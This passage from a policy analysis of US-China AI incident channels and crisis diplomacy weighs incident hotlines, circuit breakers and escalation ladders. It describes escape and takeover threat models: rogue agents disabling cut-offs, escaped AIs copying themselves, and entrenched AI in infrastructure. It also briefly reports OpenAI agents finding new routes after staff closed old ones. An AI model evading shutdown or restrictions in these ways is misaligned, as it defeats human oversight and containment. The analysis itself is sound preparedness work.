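Before the September agreement, Karson and Koh published provisional proposals that address several of these gaps. The proposals would limit the channel to technical facts about urgent incidents such as malfunctions, thefts by third parties and loss of control. Warnings would be voluntary. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. The Chinese foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. The two sides would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel working.

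They would also keep the channel outside the military, because China tends to cut military contacts when it is angry. In another IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren favour a broader standing dialogue with civilian and military groups. Participants would agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information routinely, and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren would also adapt existing defence channels, including the 48-hour telephone link, to military AI.

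Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which US and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They see it as evidence that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and that cancellation supports Karson and Koh's preference for civilians. A dialogue that included both civilians and military officers would be safer if China could suspend the military part without closing the rest.

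Karson and Koh would also keep warnings sent through the channel from saying who caused the incident. That would make it easier for a government to send a warning without admitting fault, but the technical details often reveal who was responsible. In the Hugging Face case, a server name and some stolen credentials linked the attack to OpenAI. If a company caused an incident, its government would have to choose between sending a vague warning and sending one that implicated the company.

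Outside experts also doubt that the two governments are ready. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that they lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing nonsensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

The hardest problem may be who is allowed to reply. Karson and Koh hope that China's Cyberspace Administration could pass a warning to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. That seems optimistic, because junior Chinese officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence, according to Freeman and McFarland. China might therefore confirm receipt within minutes but take days to send a useful reply.

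A warning can help even if nobody replies. If the United States sent China a description of a spreading worm and the flaw it exploited, Chinese engineers could start fixing the flaw while their leaders decided whether to answer. The refusals of 1999 and 2023 therefore matter more for consultation, where the two sides need to agree on something, than for notification.

Routine test messages would at least show how long the other side takes to answer on an ordinary day. If a reply took 12 hours, officials would know to plan for a longer wait in an emergency. A quick reply would be weaker evidence of how the other side would respond in an emergency, because China has stopped using some channels during crises even though they worked well between them.

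## What diplomacy can do in an hour, a week or a season

A warning helps only if somebody can still act on it. Writers on AI emergencies disagree about how often that will be true, and hold three main positions:

- Diplomacy is too slow, so automatic measures must do the work.
- Most dangerous events leave time, so diplomacy keeps its value.
- Diplomacy helps only where governments agreed on the tools in advance.

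An emergency aid worker warns in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* that an AI failure could spread through connected networks in minutes. Foreign Policy In Focus' *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* describes a similar danger in war, where armed forces that detect, interpret and respond to an event within minutes have little time to verify it. But the aid worker also wants governments to appoint officials who are reachable around the clock, review their legal powers to order shutdowns, and hold regular drills. Those measures would be pointless if every emergency ended within minutes.

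People who invest in long talks come close to saying that most dangerous events leave time for diplomacy, though hardly anyone says so outright. In April 2026, three researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing AI loss of control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that they found a basis for structured dialogue. But such talks can also prepare governments for a sudden emergency, so taking part doesn't commit anyone to the view that emergencies are slow. The hacking campaigns that lasted weeks and the epidemics that lasted months support that view better, but none of them was a catastrophe caused by AI, so they are a poor guide to the worst cases.

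Most detailed proposals rely on preparation. In two proposals, one with Koh and one with Godek, Karson Elmgren of IAPS argues that the United States and China need working channels before a crisis. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes people who want early-warning and incident-reporting systems now, because rules made only after a catastrophe may come too late.

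In a scenario published in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, China learns that an advanced AI in a third country is gathering resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China might call Washington on a hotline, and the two governments "may have only minutes to work together". A hotline alone wouldn't be enough, because neither government could switch off a model in another country without a prior arrangement with that country's government or the developer.

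### Within an hour

In the first hour, only automatic measures and decisions made beforehand are likely to have much effect. Suppose AI agents at an American company start attacking hospitals in several countries. An automatic cut-off could disconnect the company's data centre within seconds. A duty officer could then send the affected governments a message in a format they had all approved, stating which systems the agents attacked, which flaw they used and when the cut-off took effect. Months earlier, diplomats would have settled the format and decided who could send the message.

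The most likely failure is that the agents have already spread to computers the company doesn't control. The cut-off would then stop only part of the attack, and a message announcing that the attack was over would be false. The agents might also disable the cut-off. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised cut-off leave the systems disconnected, much as a lorry's brakes lock when they lose air pressure.

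### Within days

Technical experts can do a lot in a day without negotiation. WannaCry, the 2017 worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how private companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre led the first response in Britain, sharing information informally. That evening, an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain that the worm checked before it ran. By then, some parts of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. The attack cost the NHS £92 million.

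In a few days, technical contacts in two countries can confirm what happened, deny involvement and coordinate shutdowns or repairs. Lawfare gives the example of an American military drone or other autonomous system that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. American officers could tell their Chinese counterparts that whatever it does is unintended, and share its position and last instructions for them to compare with their own radar. A bare denial would be much less convincing, because a government that had ordered an attack would deny it too.

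These contacts can fail because nobody is in charge. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's incidents with autonomous agents, finds that the organisations responsible failed to coordinate in both of the cases it examines. It recommends a designated authority, shared evidence and a standard procedure that the organisations have agreed. Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders developed a joint procedure of this kind and practised together for an earthquake. That precedent is encouraging, but neighbours might suspect each other after an AI attack, as they would not after an earthquake, and each might withhold the evidence that the other most needed.

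### Over weeks and months

Governments with a season to act can negotiate joint measures. After a theft of model weights, for example, the United States and China could require their cloud companies to check any new customer who wanted enough chips to run the stolen model. During an epidemic, they could share samples and divide up vaccine testing.

Even a season may be too short for diplomacy that starts from nothing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the current US–China talks will take at least one to two years and produce smaller arrangements rather than a single treaty. These would include technical channels for evaluating models and confidence-building measures on cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. Open-weight models would probably overtake a stolen model before such talks ended.

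Leaders may well reach an agreement that their officials can't carry out. Asia Society points out that both countries need agencies that can test models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. Without them, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". Senior American officials also change with each administration, so a Chinese negotiator may have to start again with someone new.

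### Accidents, adversaries and speed

Gruetzemacher sorts AI emergencies by cause. Loss of control is accidental if it comes from how AI systems interact or from people's dependence on them, and adversarial if an AI deliberately works against human control.

For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset. For adversaries, he proposes a ladder of measures that officials authorise step by step:

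- Class 0: closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems, up to a single data centre.
- Class 1: restrictions on networks and computing power, coordinated with other countries.
- Class 2: shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic side effects.

It would be convenient if accidents were always fast and adversaries always slow, since circuit breakers take seconds and a ladder takes time to climb. Gruetzemacher's own examples don't follow that pattern:

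| Example | Cause | Speed | Recommended response | Does the response suit the speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade: AI systems set each other off, as in a flash crash | Accidental | Too fast for people to supervise | Circuit breaker | Yes |
| Slow capture: people depend on AI until they can't do without it | Accidental | Years | Circuit breaker | Poorly |
| Recent escape: a capable AI has got out but has no backup machines yet | Adversarial | A short window | Ladder | Only if officials can skip steps |
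| Entrenched rogue AI: it is embedded in infrastructure and prepared for a fight | Adversarial | Probably a long struggle | Ladder | Yes |

Slow capture involves no definite event that could trigger a circuit breaker. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to disempower the user. The share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Governments could set a limit for such a figure, but hardly anyone would want AI to switch off across the economy on the day it was crossed. Governments would have years to negotiate a response, but they might never face a deadline for agreeing on one.

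If an AI has only recently escaped, and officials start with closer monitoring and wait to see whether it works, the AI may use that time to copy itself elsewhere. Gruetzemacher allows automatic stops against adversaries in extreme circumstances, such as when people can no longer carry out other measures. Governments could also authorise the first steps of a response in advance, so that a duty officer could isolate a data centre without first seeking a minister's approval.

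The cause of an emergency is a better guide than its speed to when a measure should end. After an accident, engineers can remove the fault and reconnect the systems. An adversarial AI might have hidden copies of itself that restart once the network returns, so Gruetzemacher would keep the restrictions until officials had verified that the threat was gone. Diplomacy could then matter for weeks, even if the AI escaped in an hour, because a country that reconnected its data centres too early could let the AI spread to other countries again.

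Gruetzemacher doesn't explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary on the first day. OpenAI's agents would have been hard to classify, because they had no harmful goal but found new routes when staff closed the old ones. He also leaves geopolitics aside, although he acknowledges that containing an AI worldwide would require countries to cooperate or violate one another's sovereignty. Even his automatic global circuit breakers would depend partly on diplomacy, because governments would have to negotiate the protocols beforehand.

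### Ready-made tools

The fullest case for preparing such tools comes from the Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, published in March 2026. They think that competition between the United States and China makes binding global rules close to impossible for now, but that a crisis could briefly make both willing to agree. Governments should therefore have these ready:

- Draft treaties with a fixed core of duties and optional parts that suit different kinds of crisis.
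- Red lines, meaning risks that governments have declared unacceptable, which activate particular procedures when somebody crosses them.
- Emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions, with limits that courts can enforce.
- Private diplomatic channels, and teams of technical experts from allied countries who can respond together.
- Circuit breakers and kill switches that developers build into their systems.

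Wilkinson and colleagues consider multilateral talks too slow to use during an emergency but valuable beforehand, because they give governments a common vocabulary and some agreement on red lines.

One example of a ready-made treaty is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. A complete American-led draft existed years before governments were willing to adopt it, and having it made the final agreement faster. But the draft saved only the time needed to write one, and an AI emergency might be over before governments are willing to act.

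The paper's other cases suggest what makes governments willing to act together. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks already had the power to act. COVID-19 also threatened everyone, but governments argued over the virus's origin and competed for vaccines, even though the world already had a health organisation and rules for reporting outbreaks. Preparation is necessary for a quick joint response, but it can't guarantee one. An AI emergency that started inside one country's company would probably resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis, because other governments would have somebody to blame.

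In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which tools would be useful most often. They wrote scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI, then rated what governments might need to do in each. International joint action and the mobilisation of institutions came at or near the top under most ranking methods.

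The order changed when the team counted only actions that could stop the chain of events without severe side effects. Mobilising institutions often helped, but it met that standard in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32%. Governments would also have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance, because they couldn't improvise them in time. These results come from a pilot that rated only 13 of a planned 65 capabilities, with no more than two people rating each.

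The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that gives some idea of what happens without preparation. In the exercise, held in Washington on 8 April 2025, participants played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, then signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence. They had to decide what to believe and how to respond while the situation kept changing.

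One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, though a plan covering every possibility seemed impossible to him. The organisers concluded that current crisis response methods may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. This was a single workshop with a deliberately confusing scenario, and the organisers reported no decision times, so it can't show how long a real government would take to decide. Huang's doubt that a plan could cover everything is a good argument for arrangements that work in many situations, such as a duty officer with the authority to disconnect a data centre.

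### An example with invented numbers

How much diplomacy is worth depends on how harmful the slow events are compared with the fast ones. For each class of event, multiply its probability *p*, the harm *H* it would do without diplomacy, and the share *a* of that harm that diplomacy could avert. Then add the results:

expected harm averted = *p*₁*H*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*H*₂*a*₂ + *p*₃*H*₃*a*₃

Suppose one AI emergency is certain to happen and nobody has prepared for it. All the numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

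| Time until the harm is irreversible | Probability | Harm | Expected harm | Share diplomacy averts | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 60% | 10 | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Days | 30% | 20 | 6 | 15% | 0.9 |
| Minutes | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 112 | | 2.7 |

Diplomacy helps in 90% of these emergencies but averts only about 2.4% of the expected harm, because the rare sudden event is so much worse than the others. **Someone could therefore be right that most AI emergencies leave time for diplomacy and still be wrong to rely on it.**

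Agreeing on tools in advance could change this result. If those tools averted 5% of the harm from the sudden event, that would be 5 units, nearly twice what diplomacy averts in all the slower events combined.

The result also changes if the worst outcomes are not the fastest. A nuclear strike does its damage within minutes, but an engineered pandemic could take months to spread and still be catastrophic. If the harm from the slow event were 200 instead of 10, diplomacy would avert about 16% of the total expected harm, even without preparation.

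Mengesha and colleagues object to this kind of calculation because nobody knows the real numbers. Experts' forecasts about AI differ by orders of magnitude. Lowering the probability of the sudden event from 10% to 1%, and raising that of the slow one to match, would increase diplomacy's share from 2.4% to 13%. A correct ranking of risks can also mislead. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

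Mengesha and colleagues prefer tools that help in many scenarios, without giving each scenario a probability. This avoids false precision, but they acknowledge that the mix of scenarios then determines how much each kind of emergency counts. A list with twelve cyberattacks and one pandemic would favour tools against cyberattacks.

Averting even a small share of the expected harm may justify an incident channel, which Elmgren and Koh describe as one of the cheapest instruments available to either government. If the channel cost a thousandth as much as the harm it averted, it would be worth having even if it did nothing about the worst case.

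### The cost of preparing for the wrong speed

A government that prepares for emergencies lasting minutes will sometimes act on a false alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an automatic stop checks for danger every hour and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. It will trip without cause about nine times in ten years. If a real emergency happens once a decade, roughly nine of every ten stops will be mistakes. That would be a nuisance if each stop paused a test at an AI company, but intolerable if it cut off a country's electricity. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures.

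False alarms can also push people into hasty decisions. In a Taiwan scenario that Chivvis and Kavanagh wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a fake video shows Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. They thought such a video could immediately put American leaders under pressure to respond more forcefully, and that proof of the forgery might come too late to calm the public. A government that had committed itself to deciding within the hour would be especially vulnerable.

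If preparations covered only slow emergencies, nobody on duty would have the authority to act in a sudden one, and each organisation would have to decide alone, as parts of the NHS did during WannaCry. Even a slow build-up might give no more notice than a sudden attack if rogue agents hid it until they were ready.

Governments can avoid much of this dilemma by requiring stronger evidence for measures that would do more damage. Pausing a test or disconnecting one data centre is easy to undo, so a duty officer could do it on weak evidence and let technical contacts check the facts over the following days. A power cut that stops water pumps and hospital equipment needs much stronger evidence.

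The hardest case is a capable AI that may have just escaped, because only a drastic measure would be sure to stop it and confirming the escape might take days. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing so that drastic measures do less harm, for example by securing supplies of food and medicine and backup sources of power. A country that could get through a week without its networks could reasonably disconnect them before the escape was confirmed.
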